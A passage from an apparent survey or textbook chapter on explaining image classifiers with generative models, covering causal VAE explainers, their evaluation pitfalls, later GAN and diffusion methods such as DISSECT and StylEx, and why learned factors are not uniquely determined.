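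The digits are an easy test, however. A classifier with 99.6% accuracy almost always outputs the true label, so another accurate classifier would probably have produced similar sweeps, even if it relied on a different part of the digit. The sweeps show that the method can find what separates 3s from 8s, but they hardly test whether it can find what this classifier uses. A classifier with a known quirk would be more informative, such as one trained on pictures where every 8 has a bright patch in the corner.

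In the replication, Verhoeven and colleagues also ran their own parameter search for 3 and 8. It gave nine noncausal factors instead of seven and $\lambda = 0.001$ instead of 0.05, but they report no significant difference in the results. Training the explainer with the original settings took 34 minutes on a graphics card, compared with 5 minutes for the same VAE without the causal term and just over one minute for the classifier.

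### Replacing one factor at random

If a factor matters to the classifier, randomizing it should lower the classifier's accuracy. To test this, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues encoded each validation picture of clothing, replaced one factor with a random draw from its prior, decoded the new code and ran the classifier on the result. A common version of this test masks pixels, which produces unnatural pictures, whereas replacing a factor should keep the picture closer to the data.

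The fair baseline is the classifier's accuracy on pictures passed through the encoder and decoder with no factor replaced, because otherwise any damage from reconstruction would count as an effect of the factor. Replacing a causal factor lowered accuracy a lot, while replacing a noncausal one hardly lowered it.

If there is one causal factor and equal numbers of 3s and 8s, randomizing even a perfect factor should lower the accuracy to about 50%, not zero, because a random value lands on the correct side of the boundary half of the time.

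A NeurIPS reviewer of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues noticed something odd in the results: $\alpha_2$ had a higher information flow than $\alpha_1$, but replacing it cost less accuracy. The published paper doesn't explain this. One would expect the opposite, because if the two factors together determine the output, scrambling $\alpha_2$ leaves an uncertainty of

$$H(Y \mid \alpha_1) = H(Y) - I(\alpha_1; Y),$$

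which is large when $\alpha_1$ carries little information. But more uncertainty doesn't always mean more errors. Suppose $\alpha_1$ is low or high with equal probability and $\alpha_2$ has three settings, which determine the class as follows:

| | $\alpha_2 = 1$ (70%) | $\alpha_2 = 2$ (15%) | $\alpha_2 = 3$ (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$ low | T-shirt | dress | coat |
| $\alpha_1$ high | dress | coat | T-shirt |

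The information flow is 0.28 bits from $\alpha_1$ and 0.46 bits from $\alpha_2$. Redrawing $\alpha_1$ changes the class half the time, while redrawing $\alpha_2$ changes it only 46.5% of the time, because the new value is often 1 again. So the result that puzzled the reviewer is possible even if both measurements are correct.

Another, less interesting possibility is that the codes used by the two measures may be distributed differently, since information flow draws them from the prior and the replacement test starts from the codes of real pictures. The bar chart can't show which explanation is right, but either way it would be unwise to rank the causal factors by only one of these measures.

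### The comparison with pixel-based explanations

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared their sweeps with four methods that mark important pixels or patches:

- LIME divides the picture into patches, switches patches on and off, and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs.
- DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players, to give each pixel a share of the output.
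- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient at each pixel while the picture changes from a blank image to the actual one.
- L2X trains a second network to choose the patches that carry the most information about the output. In this comparison it could choose four patches of 4 by 4 pixels.

They applied all four methods to the first image of a 3 and the first image of an 8 in the validation set. The resulting maps highlight parts of the digits, but they can't separate the loops from thickness or rotation, because these involve the same pixels. The sweeps can separate them, since changing $\alpha$ changes the loops and changing one of the noncausal factors rotates the digit.

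Two reviewers of the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues questioned its comparison of saliency maps with sweeps. One said it wasn't really a comparison, because the two are different kinds of explanation, and still thought so after reading the rebuttal. The other found it strange to compare saliency maps with sample pictures, and doubted that samples would help in complex cases where people don't already know which differences matter.

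Both objections seem right to me as readings of the evidence, which consists of two digits and no measurement.

 

It would be more useful to compare against another generative model that learns disentangled factors, as the first of these reviewers also suggested. One could train the same VAE without the causal term, compute the information flow from each of its factors, and sweep the factor with the most. If that sweep looked just as clear, the causal term would be adding little except training time.

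### What 1.03 nats guarantee

Knowing $\alpha$ gives 1.03 nats of information about the clothing classifier's output, which leaves at most 0.099 bits of uncertainty. Even if that uncertainty is distributed in the worst possible way, predicting the output from $\alpha$ produces errors at most 5% of the time. The claim that $\alpha$ explains at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour is based on this limit.

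The best guess for a given $\alpha$ is the most probable class. A fixed amount of uncertainty causes the most errors when it is concentrated in a few values of $\alpha$, where the output is a coin toss between two classes, and the output is certain everywhere else. Each coin toss contributes one bit of uncertainty and a 50% chance of error. With $\pi$ for the average chance of error, this gives

$$\pi \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2} H(Y \mid \alpha) \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log_2 3 - \frac{1.03}{\ln 2}\right) \approx 0.0495,$$

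provided that the remaining uncertainty is below one bit. If the same uncertainty were spread evenly over all values of $\alpha$ and always lay between two classes, the error would be only about 1.3%. On the other hand, 1.03 is itself an estimate from random draws, and if the true value were 1.00, the bound would rise to 7.1%.

The bound covers only decoded pictures, so it can hold while the explanation fails on real ones. Suppose the classifier labels any garment with a logo as a T-shirt, and the decoder never generates logos. Then $\alpha$ could predict the output for every decoded picture and still fail for every real coat with a logo. A decoder that generates only typical garments would also raise the information, because it would leave out the borderline cases where the classifier is least certain.

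One can test the claim on real pictures by encoding them, predicting the output from $\alpha$ alone, and comparing each prediction with the classifier's output for the original, which would detect the coats with logos.

### Lost detail and changed predictions

A decoder can only draw pictures within its range. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes reconstruction as a projection onto the set $\mathcal{M}$ of images that a model can produce. If $\Pi_{\mathcal{M}}(x)$ is the projection of a picture $x$, the detail lost is

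$$\big|x - \Pi_{\mathcal{M}}(x)\big|.$$

The detail lost in reconstruction is zero for a picture the model generated and large for a real one if the model is weak. In a VAE, this loss is visible as blur. It is hard to notice in the grids of sweeps because their middle column shows reconstructions, so adding a column of originals helps.

Comparing an image with its reconstruction by eye isn't always enough. *Déjà VAE* (2026), also about detecting generated images, passes images through an autoencoder and gets copies that look identical to the originals. The copies can still produce different activations in a neural network, mainly in the intermediate layers and much less in the final one. The paper also shows that a generated image barely changes when it passes again through the autoencoder of the model that generated it. Tests of an explainer should therefore use real images, since decoded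 ones will nearly always pass.

The direct check is to run the classifier on each real picture and on its reconstruction. In *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, Bertrand and Cardei (2026) did this with 520 cropped images of breast lesions. They kept their classifiers fixed and compared three ways of reconstructing the images: two autoencoders with GAN training, and a diffusion model that partly covers an image with noise and then removes the noise. The table shows the results for telling benign from malignant lesions. Perceptual distance measures how different two images look and is 0 for identical images.

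| Reconstruction | Perceptual distance | Same prediction | Change in accuracy | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-GAN | 0.029 | 88.8% | +0.012 | +0.004 |
| VQ-VAE-GAN (discrete codes) | 0.062 | 86.5% | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Diffusion | 0.584 | 60.4% | −0.188 | −0.253 |

Bertrand and Cardei's conclusion that the autoencoders preserve the diagnosis holds on average, but even the VAE-GAN changed about 58 of the 520 predictions. Roughly 32 went from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong, so accuracy barely changed. Bertrand and Cardei point out that the changes fell on borderline cases. This may not matter much for a global explanation, but for one image in nine, a local explanation built on such a reconstruction would explain a different decision from the one the classifier made on the original image.

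The gap could well be larger for an explainer like the one for clothes. Bertrand and Cardei's autoencoders received the lesion's label as an extra input and had a connection that let spatial detail bypass the narrow code. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' explainer has to encode each garment in six numbers. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare accuracy before and after reconstruction, but accuracy stays the same if as many predictions become right as become wrong. It would be better to report how many predictions stay the same and to withhold local explanations for inputs whose predictions change.

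A classifier may make the same prediction for a reconstruction as for the original but use different evidence. Bertrand and Cardei compared saliency maps for the originals and the autoencoders' reconstructions, and found similarities between 0.78 and 0.90, where 1 means identical. The same comparison for an explainer could reveal that the classifier has switched to another cue.

### Sweeps outside the data

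A sweep can also leave the region where the decoder learned from real pictures. If a picture has $\alpha = 1.8$ and the sweep adds 3, the decoder receives 4.8, and only about one in a million draws from the prior would exceed that. The decoder still returns a picture and the classifier still returns a class, so the viewer can't tell from the grid that the sweep has left the region. Gaps can also occur closer to the centre, where each factor has an ordinary value but no real picture combines those values.

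To find them, one can count the real pictures whose codes lie near each step of the sweep and grey out the steps that have none. Showing the closest real picture beside each decoded one also helps.

A decoder that reconstructs every photograph well may still produce poor pictures along a sweep. In *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) added information from earlier encoder layers to an autoencoder's code. The reconstructions became sharper, but a diffusion model trained to generate such codes produced worse images. Du and colleagues attribute this to a geometric mismatch between encoder and decoder, and correcting it largely closed the gap. They didn't study factor sweeps, but a swept code, like a generated one, isn't the encoder's output for a real picture.

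### Several changes at once, and decoders that are too small

An entangled factor changes several visible things at once, such as the length of a garment's sleeves and its colour. Sweeping the factor in finer steps helps separate them if the sleeves grow before the colour darkens. If both happen together, one can edit the original picture by hand, lengthening the sleeves without changing the colour, and run the classifier on the result.

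A decoder that is too small is likely to produce bad pictures. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tried networks with 8 to 64 filters per layer, which had about 12,000 to 324,000 parameters for the encoder and decoder together. The smallest couldn't reach good values for both causal influence and data fidelity at once. Even the 8-filter version separated causal from noncausal factors, so its sweeps seemed to work until one compared the garments with real ones.

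One can check for this by retraining with a larger decoder and seeing whether data fidelity improves. If it does, the smaller decoder was leaving something out, no matter how high its causal influence was.

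## Later methods with VAE, GAN and diffusion decoders

The explainers that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues trained generated images of only 28 by 28 pixels, and changing one causal factor could alter several visible features at once. Later VAE methods mostly tried to separate these features by giving the latent code more structure. Methods using GANs and diffusion models replaced the VAE decoder.

### Concepts that are present or absent

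Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, wanted explanations such as "this is an E because it has a bottom stroke and a middle stroke and no right stroke". A continuous factor can't easily supply such a sentence, because none of its values clearly means "absent". They therefore build each concept from a switch $\gamma_i$, which is 0 or 1, and a variant $v_i$, which describes what the concept looks like when it is there. The decoder receives the product

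$$\psi_i = \gamma_i v_i$$

for each concept, plus some global factors for features such as slant. For the middle stroke of a letter, $\gamma_i$ decides whether the stroke exists and $v_i$ sets its length. The variant is always at least 0.5, so the decoder can't mistake a short stroke for a missing one.

Training maximises the usual VAE bound and, as in the 2020 objective, the mutual information with the classifier's output. Only the switches earn credit for influence. The method also drops the assumption that causal factors are independent. Suppose half of the letters have both a bottom and a middle stroke and the other half have neither. Independent switches would spend half of their draws on letters with just one of the two strokes. The decoder has never seen such letters, so the influence score would partly measure how the classifier reacts to bad drawings. Tran and colleagues instead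 draw combinations of switches about as often as they occur in the data $X$, using the encoder's own probabilities $q$:

$$p^*(\gamma) \approx \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \prod_i q(\gamma_i \mid x).$$

In ten training runs on digits, the independent version sometimes gave high information values even when flipping the switches barely changed the predictions. The values from the version with $p^*$ matched the effect of the flips better.

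Information flow still equals mutual information after this change, because the switches as a block are still independent of the variants and the global factors. But the equality now holds only for the block, so the score can't separate the contributions of two strokes that always occur together. To separate them, the user has to flip one switch at a time, and then the decoder must draw the rare letters after all. The computation also covers every combination of switches, which is 8 for three concepts and about a million for twenty.

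A concept can have a large influence on the classifier's output and still be hard to interpret. On the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, one switch learned to replace any 4, 7 or 9 with a 1, which reliably changes the output but doesn't explain it. Tran and colleagues therefore add two penalties, one for changing many pixels and one for adding ink in one place while removing it in another. With both penalties, the method found the top stroke that separates a 7 from a 1. This required no labelled pictures, but the researchers did specify in advance what a concept should look like. The second penalty suits pen strokes on a plain background and would make little sense for colour or age.

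The main demonstration used a classifier for the letters A to F, with three concepts and seven global factors. The concept switches came to control the bottom, right and middle strokes. The viewer sees each letter before and after a switch is flipped, and a graph of the transitions between classes. In the graph, the thickness of the arrow from E to F for "remove the bottom stroke" shows the share of E's that become F's. The team also trained O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method on the same letters, with three causal factors out of ten. Lowering the most influential factor turned one D into a B and another D into a C.

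Tran and colleagues compute an overall score by adding up these transition shares over all pairs of classes and averaging over the concepts. The printed formula includes the letters that stay in their class, which would make the total 12 for any set of concepts on six letters, so they presumably leave those out. Because most of their results appear only in charts, it is hard to tell how much better the switches are than continuous factors, except by looking at the letters.

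### Imitating the black box with a small tree

*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second classifier to imitate the black box. An encoder turns the image into a handful of factors, a mask of zeros and ones selects the factors relevant to the task, and a soft decision tree (one with gradual branching, so that gradients can train it) predicts the black box's output from them. Several black boxes can share one set of factors, though each black box has its own mask and tree.

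The training loss adds three things to the VAE bound: a term for every disagreement between the tree and the black box, a penalty on large masks and complicated trees, and the total correlation

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

which is zero when the factors $z_j$ are statistically independent across the dataset. On real pictures this needs only the black box's outputs, not its gradients.

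The factors are therefore tied to the classifier only by predicting its output, so a factor that is merely correlated with the output could enter the tree. A second training phase should reduce this risk. It draws values for the factors that the mask has marked as relevant, redraws all the others at random, decodes the result and also trains on the new image. Redrawing breaks chance associations between the two groups, as an intervention would. It can't restore a relevant factor that the mask has already dropped from the tree's inputs unless training also revises the mask.

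Every test image showed three handwritten digits, each a 0, 1 or 5. Pan and colleagues trained four black boxes on these images and a single six-factor explainer for all four.

| Task of the black box | Factors used | Depth of tree | Surrogate accuracy, first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the first digit | 1 | 2 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Odd or even | 1 | 2 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
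| Second digit equals third | 2 | 4 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Sum of the digits | 3 | 5 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

For the third task, the viewer can arrange decoded pictures on a plane, with one factor along each axis, and draw the tree's boundaries on top. The regions the tree labels "equal" match those where the decoder produces two equal digits, although the tree needlessly splits the region for two fives. With the encoder and decoder frozen, a new mask and tree reached 92.0% on an unseen task that needed one factor and 67.0% on one that needed three.

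The tree's rules are easier to check than a row of pictures, but they explain the classifier only where the two agree. For the sum of the digits, the tree gets more than a quarter of the cases wrong, and its rules can't explain the classifier's outputs in those cases.

The method also discovers less here than the word "unsupervised" suggests. The first black box outputs the value of the first digit, so training a factor to predict that output is very close to training it on labels for the first digit. The output of a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs contains much less information about ears and muzzles.

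### Selecting factors with a limit on false discoveries

A VAE with dozens of factors raises the question of which ones an explanation should mention. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, treat this as a problem of variable selection. They want to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of unimportant factors among those selected, below a chosen limit $q$. The procedure compares every factor with a decoy:

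1. Train the VAE on one part of the data and encode the other part.
2. For each factor, generate a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other factors but was made without reference to the class labels.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the label from all factors and knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes useless coefficients to zero.
4. Compute $W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde b_j|$, where $b_j$ is the coefficient of factor $j$ and $\tilde b_j$ that of its knockoff.
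5. Select every factor with $W_j \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest positive $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q.$$

An unimportant factor is as likely to get a negative score, by ranking below its knockoff, as a positive one. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive scores are due to chance. Take six factors with scores 5, 4, 3, 2.5, 0.4 and −0.5, and let $q = 0.25$. Selecting every factor that scores at least 0.4 gives a ratio of 2/5, which exceeds $q$. Selecting those that score at least 2.5 gives 1/4, which equals $q$, so the procedure selects the first four factors.

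Because of the 1 in the numerator, the condition can hold at $q = 0.1$ only if at least ten factors qualify. Otherwise the procedure selects none, so it would never select any of the six factors in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' clothing explainer. To get an explanation short enough to read, the user has to accept a looser limit.

To test the guarantee, Xu and colleagues took concepts from CelebA and generated artificial labels from a random few, so they knew which ones mattered. Knockoffs kept the false discovery rate below 0.1, while ordinary penalised regression mostly didn't. On real labels the result was less useful, because with a plain VAE the procedure selected more than 80% of the factors. On digits artificially coloured with six colours, the factors it selected included ones for colour and brightness.

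Those selections may not be errors under the method's own definition, which counts a factor as important if its true regression coefficient differs from zero at all. A factor that mostly changes colour but also bends the digit slightly will have a small nonzero coefficient, and statistical significance doesn't measure the size of a coefficient. Xu and colleagues address this by training the VAE with a prediction loss and a penalty on the number of factors the linear model uses. The method then selected far fewer factors, and in the example they show, it left out colour and brightness.

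The bigger limitation for explaining an existing classifier is that step 3 uses the true classes as labels. The procedure finds factors that predict the true class in a linear model, regardless of how the classifier behaves. Xu and colleagues checked the factors by sweeping each one from −3 to 3 and counting how often a separately trained digit classifier changed its prediction. The selected factors tended to have higher counts. The black box's outputs could replace the labels, but the coefficients would still measure association. They would also miss an effect like that of brightness on the exposure classifier, because brightness has a linear coefficient of zero there.

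### A dial for the classifier's output

Methods with GANs began before the 2020 objective and turned the procedure around. In a factor sweep, the user changes a factor and the classifier's output follows. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, let the user choose the change in output, $\delta$, and train a generator to produce the picture that goes with it. If $f(x)$ is the probability of the class and $\mathcal{I}(x, \delta)$ the altered picture, training aims for

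$$f\big(\mathcal{I}(x, \delta)\big) \approx f(x) + \delta.$$

For a face with a 0.2 probability of "smiling", setting $\delta = 0.6$ should produce the same face with a probability of about 0.8. The viewer sees a row of such pictures in which the probability rises from 0 to 1.

The generator is a GAN with an encoder in front. It receives the encoded picture and the number of the bin that contains the desired probability. Training against a discriminator pushes it towards realistic pictures, and a second loss term penalises any gap between the desired probability and the classifier's actual output. Two further terms protect the rest of the picture by penalising differences from the original when no change is requested and when a change is made and then reversed. Like O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method, this one needs the classifier's outputs and input gradients.

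This design has no separate factors. If a classifier labels a lesion as melanoma because of either a jagged border or a surgeon's pen mark next to it, the generator can satisfy every loss term by always drawing the border and never the pen mark, even though the pen mark is what an auditor would most want to know about.

Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, keep this architecture and give it $K$ dials instead of one. Each dial $k$ must be able to reach any requested probability $t$ by itself. To stop all the dials from learning the same change, they add a network $R$, the disentangler, which sees a picture before and after an edit and guesses which dial produced the difference. Its loss is

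$$\mathcal{L}_r = \mathrm{CE}\big(e_k, R(x, \bar x_k)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(e_k, R(\bar x_k, \tilde x_k)\big),$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the edited picture, $\tilde x_k$ the picture after an edit back to the original probability, $e_k$ the correct answer and CE the cross-entropy, a penalty for wrong guesses. The generator and the disentangler minimise this loss together. With two dials that both enlarge the lesion, $R$ can only guess, and each term stays around $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. It falls towards zero if one dial enlarges the lesion and the other makes its border jagged.

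The experiments are more informative than the 3s and 8s because their answers are known. In the first, the classifier accepts an artificial scene if the object is red or the floor is cyan. In the second, it detects melanoma in drawn lesions, and surgical markings are more common around the malignant ones. The third classifier detects smiles in CelebA portraits, but its training set contained only smiling people with blond hair or bangs and unsmiling people with neither. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared their method with Singla and colleagues' original and with a version of it that had several dials but no disentangler.

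| Data | Method | Correlation of requested and actual output | Distance from real images (FID) | Dials identified (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenes | One dial | 0.8 | – | – |
| | Several dials | 0.9 | – | 30.3% |
| | DISSECT | 0.8 | – | 100% |
| Drawn lesions | One dial | 0.87 | 23.8 | – |
| | Several dials | 0.81 | 24.3 | 0.7% |
| | DISSECT | 0.92 | 27.5 | 74.6% |
| Portraits | One dial | 0.85 | 13.2 | – |
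| | Several dials | 0.86 | 13.3 | 15.2% |
| | DISSECT | 0.84 | 11.1 | 96.1% |

FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. The last column reports how well a new network, trained afterwards, recognises which dial made an edit. Without the disentangler, extra dials added almost nothing because they converged on the same change. With it, one dial for the scenes controlled the floor and another the object. For the portraits, one dial made hair blond and another added bangs. For the lesions, the dials controlled features including asymmetry, jagged borders, uneven colour and the surgical markings.

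On the lesions, DISSECT's images were slightly less realistic by FID than those of both rivals, and they changed more when noise was added to the input, although Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that it did best in all categories. These weaknesses are small compared with the benefit of finding the pen marks.

Distinct dials may not be meaningful. The disentangler can use any difference it can detect, so the generator could meet its objective by adding a faint tint to every image the second dial produces. Distinct factors also may not influence the classifier's decision. In the same study, one modified VAE had perfectly distinguishable factors on the artificial scenes, but its edits never got the classifier to accept a scene. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find every bias or give each dial a clear meaning. The user also has to choose the number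 of dials, $K$. If the classifier relies on five features and the explainer has three dials, the explainer will leave out some features or combine several in one dial.

### Searching the style coordinates of a GAN

*Explaining in Style* describes the 2020 method as the closest in spirit to its own, but limited to small images and one change at a time. Its own system, StylEx, uses StyleGAN2, in which numbers called style coordinates adjust the picture at successive stages of generation. Earlier work had found that many of these coordinates each control a single visible attribute. However, a GAN trained without the classifier may not generate the details the classifier depends on.

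StylEx brings the classifier $C$ into the training in two ways. The generator receives the classifier's output for the picture as an extra input, and an additional loss compares the outputs for the original $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big].$$

This directly penalises the fault that a comparison of reconstructed and original predictions can only detect afterwards.

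The loss doesn't specify which coordinates should influence the classifier's output, so StylEx searches for them after training. To explain "dog", it takes pictures that the classifier doesn't label as dogs, moves every coordinate up and down in each of them, and records the change in the dog logit. It selects the coordinate with the largest average increase, removes the pictures for which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

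Suppose there are ten cat images. Coordinate A raises the dog logit by 3 for six of them, B raises it by 2.5 for the same six, and C raises it by 2 for the other four. Averaged over all ten, the increases are 1.8, 1.5 and 0.8. The search picks A, removes the six images it affects, and then picks C, because B has no effect on the remaining four. This keeps the list short and varied, but it omits B even if B is a different attribute on which the classifier relies heavily. For example, the list could omit a pen mark if it changes the classifier's output for the same lesions as a jagged border does.

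The search also discards any coordinate that raises the logit whether it is increased or decreased. This is meant to remove inconsistent coordinates, but it would also remove brightness for the exposure classifier, because making a well-exposed picture either darker or brighter raises its score.

For a single picture, the user can list the attributes with the largest separate effects or combine changes one at a time until the class flips. One picture of a sick leaf needed three combined changes before it was classified as healthy. The table shows the share of 1,000 pictures whose class flipped after changes to at most ten attributes. The first column of results uses a standard StyleGAN2 and picks the coordinates that differ most between the labelled classes. The second uses a standard StyleGAN2 with StylEx's search, and the third uses the full StylEx method.

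| Classifier | Coordinates that differ between classes | StylEx search only | Search and classifier in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Age, as perceived | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Gender, as perceived | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

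The gap between the first two columns reflects the difference between association and intervention. Most coordinates that differ between men and women didn't affect the classifier's output when they were changed. For faces, nearly all of the improvement came from the search, and including the classifier in training made little difference.

For the retinas, the standard GAN drew only healthy eyes, so changing its coordinates could not produce the disease. For cats and dogs, ten attributes were too few because the animals differ in so many ways. With forty, the share of pictures whose classification flipped rose to 94%, but forty attributes make a long explanation for one photograph.

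When the classifier is used in training, a high flip rate could mean that the generator learned to draw signs of the disease, or that it learned patterns that change the classifier's output but mean little to a doctor. The flip rate alone can't distinguish the two, but the top attributes for retinas and leaves matched known signs of disease, which favours the first explanation.

### Diffusion models and the labels in captions

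Most diffusion methods produce single counterfactual images, for instance by using the classifier's gradient to steer each denoising step towards another class. *LeapFactual* (2025) has the same aim but uses conditional flow matching, a related technique that trains a network to move samples smoothly from one distribution to another.

A single counterfactual image may change everything that separates two classes at once, so it doesn't isolate a concept. *Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using a diffusion model to generate series of images that lead from one class to the other. A VAE learns latent factors from these series, and the method then searches for the factors that affect the classifier. The VAE can only learn from what the diffusion model generates, so it can't learn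 a factor for surgical markings if none appear in the series.

Methods that use text-to-image models can start from attributes described in words, so nobody has to work out what a row of pictures shows and name it. In *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024), a vision-language model proposes the attributes, and a text-to-image diffusion model applies them to pictures to find those that change the classifier's output. The user gets a list of named attributes with edited pictures of each.

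But a text-to-image model learns these names from captioned pictures, so when it adds "a jagged border", it reproduces what caption writers meant by those words, along with whatever else their pictures had in common. CLIP's concept vectors depend on captions in the same way, but here the dependence also affects the pixels. Pan and colleagues make the related point that borrowing concepts from CLIP or other datasets doesn't fully remove the human labour of annotation.

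Relying on named concepts is mostly a worthwhile trade-off for everyday objects. It is less suitable in domains where nobody knows which attributes matter, which is where the case for learning without labels was strongest. A sign of disease that no doctor has described won't be in the captions, so users can't prompt for it and a vision-language model is unlikely to propose it. The explanation will then consist of the closest named concepts. For example, if the classifier responds to a faint texture that tends to accompany redness, the explanation may well list "redness". If the image model also adds the texture when it adds redness, the edit will seem to confirm that the classifier responds to redness.

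Leaving out the prompt only partly helps, because a pretrained text-to-image model's internal representation is organised around captions, so directions found inside it will favour distinctions that people write about. One could test this directly by training a classifier on a feature without a common name, such as a particular frequency of background ripple, and checking whether the method finds it. A method that uses a GAN or VAE trained only on the relevant images has a better chance of finding the ripple, provided the decoder can draw it.

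### Realistic pictures and the generator's habits

In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' artificial scenes, the GANs produced more realistic images than the modified VAEs. A network trained to tell generated images from real ones was right at least 94.9% of the time with the modified VAEs, but only about half the time, which is chance, with the GANs. StylEx extended the range from digits and garments to photographs of faces, cats, birds, leaves and retinas. Explanations could now show details that a narrow VAE would blur away, such as the shape of an animal's pupils.

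A realistic edit can still mislead viewers about the classifier. For example, the biased smile data contain no smiling people who have dark hair without bangs. Suppose a generator is trained only on these pictures to explain a classifier that uses only the mouth. The generator has to change the mouth to raise the probability of a smile. But the discriminator would treat a smiling, dark-haired face without bangs as fake, because the real pictures include no such faces. The generator therefore does better if it also adds blond hair or bangs. The edited picture is convincing and raises the classifier's output, but it leads the viewer to conclude wrongly that the classifier uses hair.

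Measures of realism can't detect this error, because it improves the score. The more faithfully a generator reproduces the data, the less likely it is to separate features that occur together there. A VAE has the same problem, but viewers are less likely to trust its blurry images.

The remedy is to keep the generator's data fixed and change the classifier. Singla and colleagues did this by comparing a classifier trained on biased data with one trained on unbiased data. If bangs appear in the rows for both, they probably come from the generator, but if they appear only for the biased classifier, that classifier is the likely source. Someone who has to explain a single black box can train a second classifier on data where the suspected attribute is unrelated to the class, but this requires knowing which attribute to suspect and having labels for it.

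## What the learned factors mean

An explainer with two causal factors for a clothing classifier may learn one factor for sleeve length and one for garment width. It may instead learn two mixtures, one that lengthens the sleeves while widening the garment and one that lengthens them while narrowing it. The images produced by varying each factor look quite different in the two cases, but the ideal form of the objective, which combines causal influence with fidelity to the data, gives both explainers the same score.

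### Rotating the factors

Let $R$ be a rotation of the causal factors $\alpha$, and define new factors and a new decoder by

$$\alpha' = R\alpha, \qquad g'(\alpha', \beta) = g(R^T\alpha', \beta).$$

The new decoder undoes the rotation and then applies the old decoder. The VAE's prior is unchanged by rotation, so $\alpha'$ has the same prior as $\alpha$ and the decoded images have the same distribution. Since $\alpha'$ also determines $\alpha$, $I(\alpha'; Y) = I(\alpha; Y)$. Both terms of the objective therefore keep their values.

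If $\alpha_1$ is sleeve length and $\alpha_2$ is width, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$\alpha'_1 = \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \alpha'_2 = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Raising $\alpha'_1$ by 1 now raises sleeve length and width by 0.71 each.

The rotation does change how much influence each factor appears to have. Suppose there are two causal factors and the classifier uses only one of them, sleeve length, with the same flat decision boundary as in the earlier example. Before the rotation, the information flow to the output is 0.38 nats from sleeve length and 0 from the other factor. After a 45-degree rotation, it is 0.15 nats from each, although the two factors together still carry 0.38. A bar chart of the flow from each factor would then suggest that the classifier uses two equally important aspects, when it uses only one.

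Measuring each factor's influence separately and averaging the results would break this tie, because the average is 0.19 before the rotation and 0.15 after it. This variant of the objective favours concentrating influence in a few factors, but people may still be unable to name those factors.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say they aim to separate what is relevant to the classifier from what isn't. They don't claim a one-to-one match between factors and meaningful features. This separation resembles the content-style separation that Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) define in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, where changing a picture's style while keeping its content fixed doesn't affect the content part of the code. Under this definition, the style part may still depend on the content.

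That gap affects sweeps even with a single causal factor. Suppose the explainer for 3s and 8s has slant and thickness as two noncausal factors, and this pair is rotated by an angle that depends on $\alpha$, say 0 degrees at $\alpha = 0$ and 90 degrees at $\alpha = 1$. The pair still has a round distribution for every $\alpha$, so the objective stays the same. But a sweep holds the rotated pair fixed, so as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, a strongly slanted digit of average thickness becomes upright and very thick while it changes class. The ideal objective therefore doesn't determine what it means to hold the other factors fixed.

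A linear decoder can't do this, but a neural network could. In the published sweeps, slant and thickness stayed much the same, so something outside the ideal objective must favour the simpler arrangement.

### Why a VAE prefers some axes

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace the preference to a simplification in the usual encoder, which gives each factor its own spread but can't represent correlated uncertainty, such as "either the sleeves are longer or the garment is wider". They assume that people adopted this restriction mainly for computational convenience, hence the "by accident" in the title.

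The encoder's spread acts as noise on the code, and the decoder turns this noise into errors in the picture. The VAE's penalty makes precision costly, so training has a limited amount to distribute among the factors. With two factors, let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the changes in the pixels when each factor rises by one unit. The expected squared error from the noise is

$$\|J_1\|^2\sigma_1^2 + \|J_2\|^2\sigma_2^2 \;\geq\; 2\,\|J_1\|\,\|J_2\|\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

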